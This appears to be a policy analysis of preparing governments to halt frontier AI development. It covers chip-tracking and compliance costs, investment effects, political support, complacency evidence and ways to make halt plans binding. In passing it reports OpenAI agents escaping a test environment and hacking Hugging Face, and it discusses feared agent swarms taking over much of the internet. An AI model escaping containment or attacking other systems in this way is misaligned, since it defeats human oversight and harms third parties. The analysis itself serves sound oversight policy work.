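Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate, annual revenue would be $463 billion. The table estimates what readiness might cost the company each year, counting lost sales as lost gross profit.

| Cost to Nvidia | Low | Middle | High | Guesses behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
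| Design changes | $50m | $150m | $500m | 100, 300 or 1,000 engineers at $500,000 each |
| Reporting | $5m | $20m | $214m | High: the most that one official estimate allows |
| Delays | $118m | $828m | $3.5bn | Every data-centre chip waits an extra day, week or 30 days, at a financing cost of 10% a year |
| Sales lost to distrust | $580m | $2.9bn | $11.6bn | 1%, 5% or 20% of buyers outside the US and China go elsewhere |
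| **Total** | **$0.8bn** | **$3.9bn** | **$15.9bn** | |
| **Share of revenue** | **0.2%** | **0.8%** | **3.4%** | |

Only the figures for Nvidia's sales and profit margin are measured. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act's reporting requirements would cost companies less than $214 million a year. It didn't count the cost of adding security features to chips that need an export licence, because the law treats those features as conditions of the licence. Representative Bill Huizenga's June text, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the Commerce Department to analyse what such features could cost.

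Delay could cost far more than design work or paperwork. If every data-centre chip waited an extra week, about $8.3 billion of finished chips would sit idle at any time, and financing them at 10% would cost $828 million a year. Nvidia's H200 chips for China already have to pass an inspection in the United States before shipment, according to PolicyRisk. A registry can avoid most of the delay by recording chips as they leave the factory and letting inspectors check them after delivery.

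Deadlines affect the design cost. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an early version of the Chip Security Act called for location checks within 180 days and allowed officials to require further features, such as slowing a chip down, within two years. A software update might meet the first deadline, but a tamper-resistant feature may need a new chip. Adding one to a chip generation already being designed would be much cheaper than changing a finished product.

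Lost sales are the largest and least certain cost. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a tracking mandate would make buyers suspect growing American control, and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the familiar worry about hackers. Either concern could drive away customers who would accept the same location checks if they were optional.

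China offers the clearest evidence that such talk can hurt sales. In August 2025, after American discussion of back doors and kill switches, Chinese officials pressed local companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. But Beijing also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost to distrust alone. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The table therefore counts only buyers in other foreign countries, who have bought about 18% of the AI compute sold since 2022.

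### What cloud companies would pay

At 86 cents per chip-hour, the hardware in a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $750 million a year. Ten compliance staff at $300,000 each and four two-hour drills would cost the site's owner another $3.7 million, or 0.5% of the hardware cost. With five staff and no drills, it would be 0.2%.

Checking the chips' work would cost more than employing the staff. Rerunning 1% of all customer requests for inspectors would cost up to $7.5 million in extra computing. Adding 30 compliance staff would bring the total to 2.3%. These staffing levels are guesses, but they suggest officials could save cloud companies a lot of money by rerunning smaller samples.

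Compliance would be harder for small providers. A company with 1,000 chips spends about $7.5 million a year on hardware, so two compliance staff would add 8% to that. Some might leave the business, which would make chips easier to track but reduce competition for the largest cloud companies. A short standard report and free government software would reduce the burden.

The best-known outside estimate comes from Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander starts with the annual budgets of two groups that test AI models, which he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He assumes OpenAI would need $25 million to do similar work, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more he expected GPT-6 to cost. People at AI companies told him to multiply by ten to allow for delay and complexity, so he puts the cost of the first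 wave of safety laws at 1% of training costs. He adds "maybe another 1%" for outside audits and chip location checks.

The second figure is little more than a hunch, and Alexander says he doesn't know the exact details of those proposals. It is similar to the estimate for a large cloud site, but both mostly reflect how expensive AI hardware is compared with staff. His figure also doesn't cover emergency drills or shutdown systems. For a model that costs $25 billion to $75 billion to train, 1% is still $250 million to $750 million.

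### What a possible halt does to investment

Suppose a company spends $5 billion on a data centre that will earn $1.5 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. Without a halt, the annual return is 15.2%. Now suppose investors expect some chance each year of a halt that lasts for the rest of the site's life. If all chips must be switched off, the income stops. If inference can continue, assume half the income remains, in line with OpenAI's even split of compute in 2025.

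| Chance of a halt each year | Expected return if inference continues | Expected return if all chips are off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 1% | 14.7% | 14.1% |
| 2% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| 5% | 12.4% | 9.5% |

All the inputs are invented, but the comparison is useful. An investor who needs a 14% return would still build despite a 2% yearly chance of a halt if inference could continue, but not if every chip had to be off. Half the income may also be a cautious assumption, because the owner could switch training chips to serving customers. Nvidia told investors in its *2026 Annual Report* that inference "runs continuously and directly drives revenue", though it has an interest in saying so. A short stop would matter much less. Turning off this site for 72 hours would cost about $12 million in lost income.

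Readiness could even help investors, because a government with good monitoring is less likely to have to turn everything off. This data centre returns 14.1% with either a 1% yearly chance of a full shutdown or a 2% yearly chance of a halt that spares inference. If better monitoring allowed inference to continue, the chance of a halt could therefore double without lowering the return.

Chipmakers are exposed too, because they order supplies long in advance. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer. If a halt made all those commitments worthless, a 1% yearly chance of a halt would mean an expected loss of $3.9 billion, about as much as the middle estimate for all of Nvidia's readiness costs. This is an upper limit, since Nvidia could presumably cancel some orders or resell some parts. The risk also exists whether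 or not governments prepare for a halt, so only the amount that preparing adds to the risk should count as a cost of readiness.

Nvidia's filings describe related risks. It may have to take over long-term leases if its partners fail to meet their obligations, and it must buy some cloud capacity that AI cloud companies can't sell, according to Hudson Labs' *Nvidia Q2 2027 earnings*. A long halt could trigger both at once, while Nvidia's own sales were falling.

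OpenAI's 11-day pause and the state legislators' call for a pacing framework had no obvious effect on demand for chips. Both fell within Nvidia's latest quarter, in which its revenue grew 20% from the quarter before, and the company forecast a further rise to about $130 billion. This is weak evidence about how investors would react to a real halt, because customers had placed many of those orders months earlier and OpenAI's pause was voluntary and brief. Interest rates on loans for new data centres would be better evidence, especially around any vote in Congress on a power to halt the whole industry.

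## Whether readiness is politically easier than an immediate pause

Supporters of halt readiness think it can win votes that an immediate pause can't. Preparation would cost the United States little now, about $420 million a year at the middle estimate. A pause would threaten an investment boom, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to it. Legislators can vote for a chip registry without committing to vote for a halt later, and people who disagree about the danger can support the same tools.

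These advantages may count for less in practice. The cost is small in total, but much of it falls on a few chipmakers and cloud companies, which gives them good reason to lobby against the measure. Campaigners will also find it hard to rally support for a measure that doesn't commit anyone to a halt. And opponents who suspect that a government able to halt AI will eventually do so won't be much reassured that nobody has decided yet.

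### The employees' letter of July 2026

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is the best evidence that people who wouldn't support a pause will support preparing for one. Employees of frontier AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. They asked only that the US government support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day and 1,324 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

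The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its wording. In an unofficial copy of the list from the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

The signers were also a small part of the workforce. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count that divides early signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. By this count, 9.8% of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or about 4% across the three. Many of the others may never have considered signing, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The letter is therefore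 strong evidence about these companies' leaders but weak evidence about their other employees.

The letter's signers disagreed so much about a pause that they could hardly have signed the same letter on that question. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping". Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

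Part of that agreement came from vague wording. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was "softpedaling", because readers could take its phrase "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems, while signers could take it to mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was deliberately as ambiguous as possible, and thought this was the right choice. It probably was, if the aim was to get signatures. But legislators can't be this vague, because a law has to specify which dangers justify an order.

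### The letters of 2023 and 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't stop quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. No leading developer paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed, publicly launched his own AI company less than four months later. Governments started to pay more attention. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that October, and Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November, but neither led to a pause.

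In October 2025 the same institute organised a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, and they were more politically varied than the 2023 signatories. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The heads of the three leading developers again did not sign, and no government has adopted the ban.

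The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than either request to stop, but the totals aren't comparable because only company employees could sign it. More importantly, people who run AI companies signed this request for tools after refusing to sign the requests to stop.

The softer request may not explain this change, because three years had also passed. By 2026, AI had become far more capable and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, so some executives might also have been more open to a pause. A better test would compare what the same people said about both ideas at the same time, and Amodei's essays come close to allowing that comparison.

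### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's 14-day wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) argued that AI companies must slow down and proposed a three-step plan. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

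1. Companies admit outside evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He added that pacing doesn't mean halting training. In his view, the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

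*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes companies can build it safely. But he wants mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a government power to block the training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. He would also prohibit companies from using a much stronger new model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Amodei therefore supports much of what a halt would need while rejecting the halt itself, as one would expect if readiness is politically easier than a pause.

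Anthropic has begun a shorter version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control. The waits would then buy

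6 × 14 = 84 days.

He wants Anthropic to stop now, whatever its competitors do.

The AI Futures Project reached a lower figure by modelling. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that 14-day waits would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, on the generous assumption that they began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. The estimates are very uncertain, but they support Häggström's complaint that the 14-day wait gains little time. Lifland sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice.

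Lifland and his colleagues want a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume the work, but as slowly as they could without losing. Even so, Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. People who want a pause and people who reject one can therefore agree on these tools while disagreeing about when to use them.

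### Opposition from the White House, chipmakers and China

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, rejects the whole approach. In September he argued that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He is right that one company can stop its own work, as OpenAI did later that month. But a company that stops alone may lose ground to its rivals, and an agreement among competitors to stop together could break antitrust law.

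Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that only they can afford. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his objection that compliance costs wouldn't work for "the long tail of small custom models". This objection is fair when applied to audits for every model, but weaker when applied to halt readiness. The AI Kill Switch Act, for instance, would cover only models that cost at least $100 million to train, which excludes almost every start-up. The objection will become stronger as algorithms improve and officials have to watch smaller clusters.

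President Trump has also opposed slowing AI development because he worries China would gain an advantage. But he has been willing to accept voluntary measures, and on 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves.

Chipmakers have mostly fought particular tools rather than the idea of pacing. Nvidia campaigned against kill switches in chips, and its trade association resisted mandatory tracking. Nvidia also signed an open letter that Microsoft organised in July, four days before "Pacing the Frontier". The letter's 235 corporate signers defended open-weight models, arguing that a few closed models would be single points of failure and that outside researchers can examine open ones for weaknesses. OpenAI later signed the letter. Supporting pacing and defending open-weight models are compatible as long as "pacing" stays undefined, but a halt that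 stopped companies from training new open-weight models would force OpenAI to choose between them.

Chinese views are harder to judge. President Xi has called for China and the US to coordinate on AI safety, and a few prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. But Chinese regulators have objected to the tracking and shutdown features that some Americans want in chips. Beijing seems to favor coordination in general, but not any version that Washington could control. "Pacing the Frontier" offers little evidence about Chinese views because its signers addressed only the US government.

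### What the polls measure

Most polls ask whether AI should slow down or stop, not whether the government should prepare to stop it. The nearest comparison comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. On a separate question, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development".

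The 56-point gap between support for stopping and support for safety standards exaggerates the difference. People could choose only one of the four speeds, but they could support the standards without giving up another option. Some of the 47% might also have accepted a stop if asked about it separately. Supporting safety standards is also different from supporting inspectors with the power to shut a data centre. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar pattern twelve days earlier, with Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

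Opposition grows when the question is about superintelligence. In a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building AI that is "smarter than humans at nearly everything" (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). People may find it easier to oppose a future AI system than to give up improvements to the chatbot they use.

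In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Competition with China, Trump's main argument against a slowdown, therefore seems to matter less to the public than keeping AI under human control.

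But few people appear to vote on the issue. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, one of the legislators behind the call for a pacing framework. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. This low ranking is more credible than most results from an interested sponsor, because Bores would presumably have preferred a high one.

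Pollsters could easily run a better poll by asking one random group whether the US should build the means to halt AI without using them yet, and another whether it should halt AI now. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about 4 points would be hard to attribute to chance. A third group could be asked the first question after hearing that readiness involves inspectors in data centres and fines for companies, which would show how much support depends on omitting those details.

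### From signatures to laws

Readiness does well on the tests that cost supporters the least.

| Test | Readiness | Immediate pause |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies in 2026 | Tens of thousands of people in 2023, but no head of the three leading developers |
| Company support | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter | Amodei rejects a general pause; OpenAI has briefly paused some of its own work |
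| Bipartisan sponsors | Bills on chip tracking and emergency orders have them | The closest bill, a ban on superintelligence, comes from Bernie Sanders and a Democrat |
| Laws passed | State laws on reporting and audits; no federal power to order a halt | None |
| Public money | Export-control budgets, which pay for a small part of the work | None needed until a government orders one |

After the letter, bipartisan sponsorship is the best sign of political support for readiness. Republicans and Democrats have worked together on the Chip Security Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the SAFE AI Act, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, has been negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But sponsoring a bill takes little political commitment. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement.

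The three chip bills have the best prospects, because they could pass as part of the defence bill, which Congress approves almost every year. Amodei supports all three, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But the bills' supporters mainly want to keep advanced technology from China, so the part of readiness closest to becoming law is advancing mostly for reasons other than readiness.

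The bills that would create emergency orders face a longer wait. Any that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. He might find it easier to accept a law that let his administration decide when to issue the orders, since the law alone wouldn't slow anything down. That would be a political advantage over a pause, although the law would need safeguards against selective orders.

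Spending is the weakest test for readiness, since most of the export-control bureau's work is unrelated to a halt. Companies have made more visible sacrifices, some of them by slowing down. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by six weeks. A short pause has proved easier than readiness in this limited sense, because one company can do it without a vote. An industry-wide pause would be much harder, and neither company has offered one.

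### When the text becomes specific

Support for readiness may shrink once a bill specifies inspections and penalties. Anthropic's October draft bill shows how quickly details can divide people who agreed on the principle. Critics attacked its override of some state AI laws and its definition of a catastrophe, and a senior Anthropic official soon retreated from parts of the bill, as Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

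That episode only partly supports the prediction, because many of the critics thought the draft was too weak and weren't objecting to inspectors or fines. A stricter bill might have kept their support but lost the support of others.

The companies have also kept endorsing stricter measures as the proposals became more detailed, though they face no fines for ignoring what they endorse. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

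Company support could even hurt a bill in Congress. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Curi found lawmakers in both parties losing patience with them. The Republican senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", while the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna said the public can't trust billionaires to keep it safe. A sponsor who presents a bill as the industry's request may lose votes in both parties.

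The companies' backing would mean more if it applied to specific legislation. When Congress returns in January, OpenAI and Anthropic could say publicly whether they accept a named bill, including its provisions for letting inspectors in, imposing fines and stopping their training runs.

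## Complacency, and whether anyone would use the system

Two objections to halt readiness would remain even if Congress paid for it. One is that people will feel safer once a halt system exists, and so take less care or stop asking for an immediate pause. The other is that leaders would never order a halt, because experts would dispute the evidence, the losses would begin at once and a rival might keep developing AI. If both objections are right, building the system would reduce caution without ever leading to a halt.

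### Experiments on solar geoengineering

Nobody seems to have tested whether being ready to halt AI makes people complacent about it. The closest case researchers have studied is solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Critics worry that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions, an effect known as moral hazard.

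Most experiments haven't found this effect. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024) describes one with a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. Some read about geoengineering, while others read about climate change in general or a different topic. They could then give money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities, or click on links to climate petitions. Reading about geoengineering made no significant difference, and further tests provided evidence against a large effect. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* reports a similar result for support for emissions policies among 2,509 US residents. Those who read about geoengineering became less confident that technology could solve the problem without emissions cuts.

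Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users and found little effect in either direction, except from extreme messages. One called geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse", according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024).

Some descriptions of geoengineering seem to cause complacency, as Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) found in *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*. According to SRM360's *Navigating Plan C*, one study found this effect when the text called geoengineering a "great solution" that needed little else, but not when it was neutral.

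These studies asked people to decide alone, but in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), 104 people played a game in groups of four. Each group started with 200 tokens, which the players could exchange for money, and faced a disaster that would take any tokens they hadn't protected. Each token a player gave up protected 1% of everyone's remaining tokens, so a group that gave up 100 protected all the rest. In some sessions, if a group gave up fewer than 100, any member could use a free backup that would either save all the remaining tokens or destroy them.

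| Chance that the backup works | Average tokens given up by a group | Groups that reached 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No backup available | 78 | 8% |
| 10% | 95 | 39% |
| 30% | 92 | 33% |
| 50% | 93 | 36% |
| 90% | 65 | 8% |

A risky backup made people more careful, perhaps because they feared that somebody else would gamble with it. With a reliable one they contributed less, although the drop wasn't statistically significant. *Climate Intervention and Mitigation* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2026) reports a later experiment with a similar pattern. The backup generally increased cooperation, but contributions fell significantly as it became more effective and more certain. The lesson for halt readiness is to avoid overselling it, because officials who announce that they can stop AI at any time would be describing something like the reliable 90% backup.

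Fear of complacency can also do damage. In the game described in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), one player acted as a policymaker and decided whether to use geoengineering. The other players kept contributing when the policymaker used it. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so withheld geoengineering when it would have left everyone better off.

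These results carry over only partly. Geoengineering is an alternative to cutting emissions, whereas halt readiness is a means of carrying out a pause, so readiness would displace an immediate pause mainly if politicians felt they had already done enough. SRM360 also cautions that individual attitudes are a poor guide to how companies or governments might behave. The experiments are decent evidence that ordinary people don't relax just because they hear about a backup, but very weak evidence about whether a senator who wants to avoid voting for a pause would use an earlier vote for a chip registry as an excuse.

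### How much lost chance of a pause is too much

The earlier rule for when to prepare included this risk in the general cost, *C*. Giving it a separate term makes it easier to examine. Preparation is then worthwhile if

*p* × *g* × *L* > *C* + *d* × *V*.

Here *d* is the drop in the chance of an immediate pause, and *V* is the average value of such a pause, after subtracting the AI benefits it would delay. *C* now covers only the other costs.

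In the earlier example, starting now had an expected benefit of $140 billion and a cost of $20 billion. Preparation therefore breaks even when

*d* = ($140 billion − $20 billion) ÷ *V*.

| Assumption about an immediate pause | Value of the pause | Break-even drop in its chance |
|---|---|---|
| It would certainly avert the whole $10 trillion loss | $10 trillion | 1.2 points |
| The danger is certain, but an unprepared pause works only 30% of the time | $3 trillion | 4 points |
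| The same, but the danger is only 10% likely | $300 billion | 40 points |

If an immediate pause has a 3% chance, preparation can lower that chance by at most three percentage points. On the second assumption, preparation is worthwhile even if it eliminates the chance, but on the first, the loss would outweigh the benefit. People who think an immediate pause would work are therefore right to worry most about preparation displacing it.

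If both *L* and *V* were a thousand times larger, the break-even drop in the first row would only rise from 1.2 points to 1.4, so even somebody who expects extinction has to ask whether preparation makes a pause less likely.

All these inputs are invented, and *d* is the hardest to estimate. A survey could measure part of it by asking people whether they support an immediate pause, either before or after telling them that the government is building the means for one. *d* might be negative, which would mean that preparation makes a pause more likely.

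### Why a leader might not give the order

Suppose a government plans to halt AI development whenever a model has a 20% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 billion and a halt costs $60 billion, so the plan looks easy to follow. When officials have to decide, experts disagree about the risk and the officials settle on an estimate of 10%, which lowers the expected loss to $100 billion. They also think there is an even chance that a rival will carry on and cause the disaster anyway. That makes the halt worth only $50 billion, less than it costs, so they don't order it.

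The timing makes this worse, since the cost of a halt arrives immediately and the disaster may come after the next election. Waiting for better evidence also looks cheap each time. If every week's delay adds a 0.5% chance of disaster, 20 such weeks add up to

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Leaders should change a plan if the danger turns out to be smaller than they thought, but they can foresee most of these difficulties. Evidence about a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone will nearly always be open to dispute, so a government that waits for agreement will probably never halt.

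The current US administration has already made the argument about rivals. On 8 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Still, "never" is too strong, because in June the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on evidence that the company disputed. But the government gave up little by issuing that order, and it didn't stop any American company from training.

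A similar problem affects voluntary plans. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that companies shouldn't stop alone without a plan for what happens if the race continues. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants leading safety-minded companies to pause together late in the race and use their lead for safety research. They would have to stop when their models were most valuable and their rivals closest. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Irving replies that a company could pause now and resume if nobody followed. He points out that a promise to pause later requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence, which they tend not to do.

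### What happened to companies' promises

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said the policy implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These are much the same reasons that leaders would give if the objection is right.

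Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. The company had at least announced the change openly, and it later delayed its next model by six weeks, a sacrifice that no rule seems to have required. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect. Amodei also wrote that if he and his colleagues stopped believing they could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a new promise to pause, but there is no published test for when it would apply.

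OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for halting development of models with "Critical" capabilities until the company had specified suitable safeguards. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet that threshold for hacking. The company had already slowed some research but was also revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It released Astra on 3 September. Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the company both wrote the rules and tested the model.

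OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that its staff had experienced directly. Axios reported that Sam Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Leaders may therefore respond more to an actual accident than to a test score, which is discouraging for a system meant to work before the first serious accident.

The evidence for this second objection is better than the evidence for complacency, but it comes from two companies revising voluntary policies. A government bound by a statute might behave differently.

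### Making the plan harder to abandon

| Remedy | How it helps | How leaders could still avoid a halt | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | Nobody has to make the first decision | Suspend the rule | Good for stock-market pauses of minutes; none for a long, costly stop |
| Default halt that leaders must lift | Indecision prolongs the halt | Lift it at once | Mostly argument |
| Regular small uses | Staff practise, and leaders see that a stop is survivable | Stop only when it is cheap | A few short company pauses |
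| Published threshold | Outsiders can see when a leader ignores it | Rewrite it | Anthropic and OpenAI both revised theirs |

A published threshold is the weakest of these on its own, because whoever must obey it can usually change it. It would be stronger in a law that only the legislature could amend. Even an automatic trigger isn't safe from political pressure, as China showed when it suspended its stock-market circuit breaker within a week of introducing it.

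Making a halt the default could make a large difference. Suppose officials facing disputed evidence agree to act only 30% of the time. If they must act to start a halt, 30% of justified halts will happen. If halts start automatically and officials must act to lift them, 70% of justified halts will continue. But 70% of needless halts will continue too, and letting halts run indefinitely by default would conflict with the expiry dates that protect against abuse.

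Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is a mild version of a default halt, and an agency could extend it. Anthropic's 14-day version would also give staff regular practice.

The best combination is probably a legal compute threshold that triggers a short halt, which continues for up to 30 days unless a named official lifts it and publishes the reasons. A longer halt should require an explicit decision. This wouldn't force anyone to halt AI development for years, but it would remove the easiest way to avoid a halt, which is to keep waiting for more evidence.

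### Hurrying to finish first

Developers who expect a halt system may try to finish their largest training runs before it is ready. Hurrying need not cost much. A run that needs 50,000 chips for 180 days could instead use 100,000 for 90 days. Either way it takes

50,000 × 180 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours,

or about $186 million of hardware time at 86 cents an hour. The developer mainly has to find the extra chips, and splitting the work among more of them will waste some time.

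People have behaved this way under other rules. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that landowners in North Carolina cut their pines earlier when protected woodpeckers lived nearby, because the birds' arrival could bring restrictions on logging. Barnett argues, without data, that states might stockpile chips before a ban. There seems to be no public evidence that any AI developer has sped up a training run to get ahead of a halt system. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training in 2026 while lawmakers were discussing emergency powers, although a developer's rush to beat a halt could easily be mistaken for a rush to beat competitors.

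Governments can reduce the incentive to rush training before a halt. A halt order should cover further training of existing models, and officials should be able to limit the use of models that companies rushed to finish. A law that exempted every run begun before a certain date would increase the incentive, because developers would hurry to start runs before then.

### Whether preparation makes a halt more likely

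Supporters have a reply to each objection. The first is that preparation makes a halt thinkable, since people can discuss a practical procedure more easily than an appeal to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed "Pacing the Frontier" because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. Mowshowitz thinks the letter won wide support partly because it distinguished preparing to act from acting now.

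Within two months of the letter, the heads of the leading laboratories had endorsed a slower pace and OpenAI had paused its most capable models. This is some evidence against a strong complacency effect among these companies, but it doesn't prove that preparation helped, because the Hugging Face attack may explain much of the change.

The other reply, which has weaker evidence, is that preparation shows rivals that a government is serious, so each has less reason to fear stopping alone. China has called the American push for a slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, though President Xi has since called for coordination on AI safety. Lifland wants a real pause partly because it would convince China that the United States is serious, and preparation alone would show much less commitment. A $420 million budget wouldn't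 persuade Beijing of much, especially if most of it paid for tracking chips that Washington wants to keep out of China. Inviting Chinese inspectors to watch a shutdown drill at an American data centre would be more convincing, because a government that never intended to halt would have little reason to accept the intrusion.
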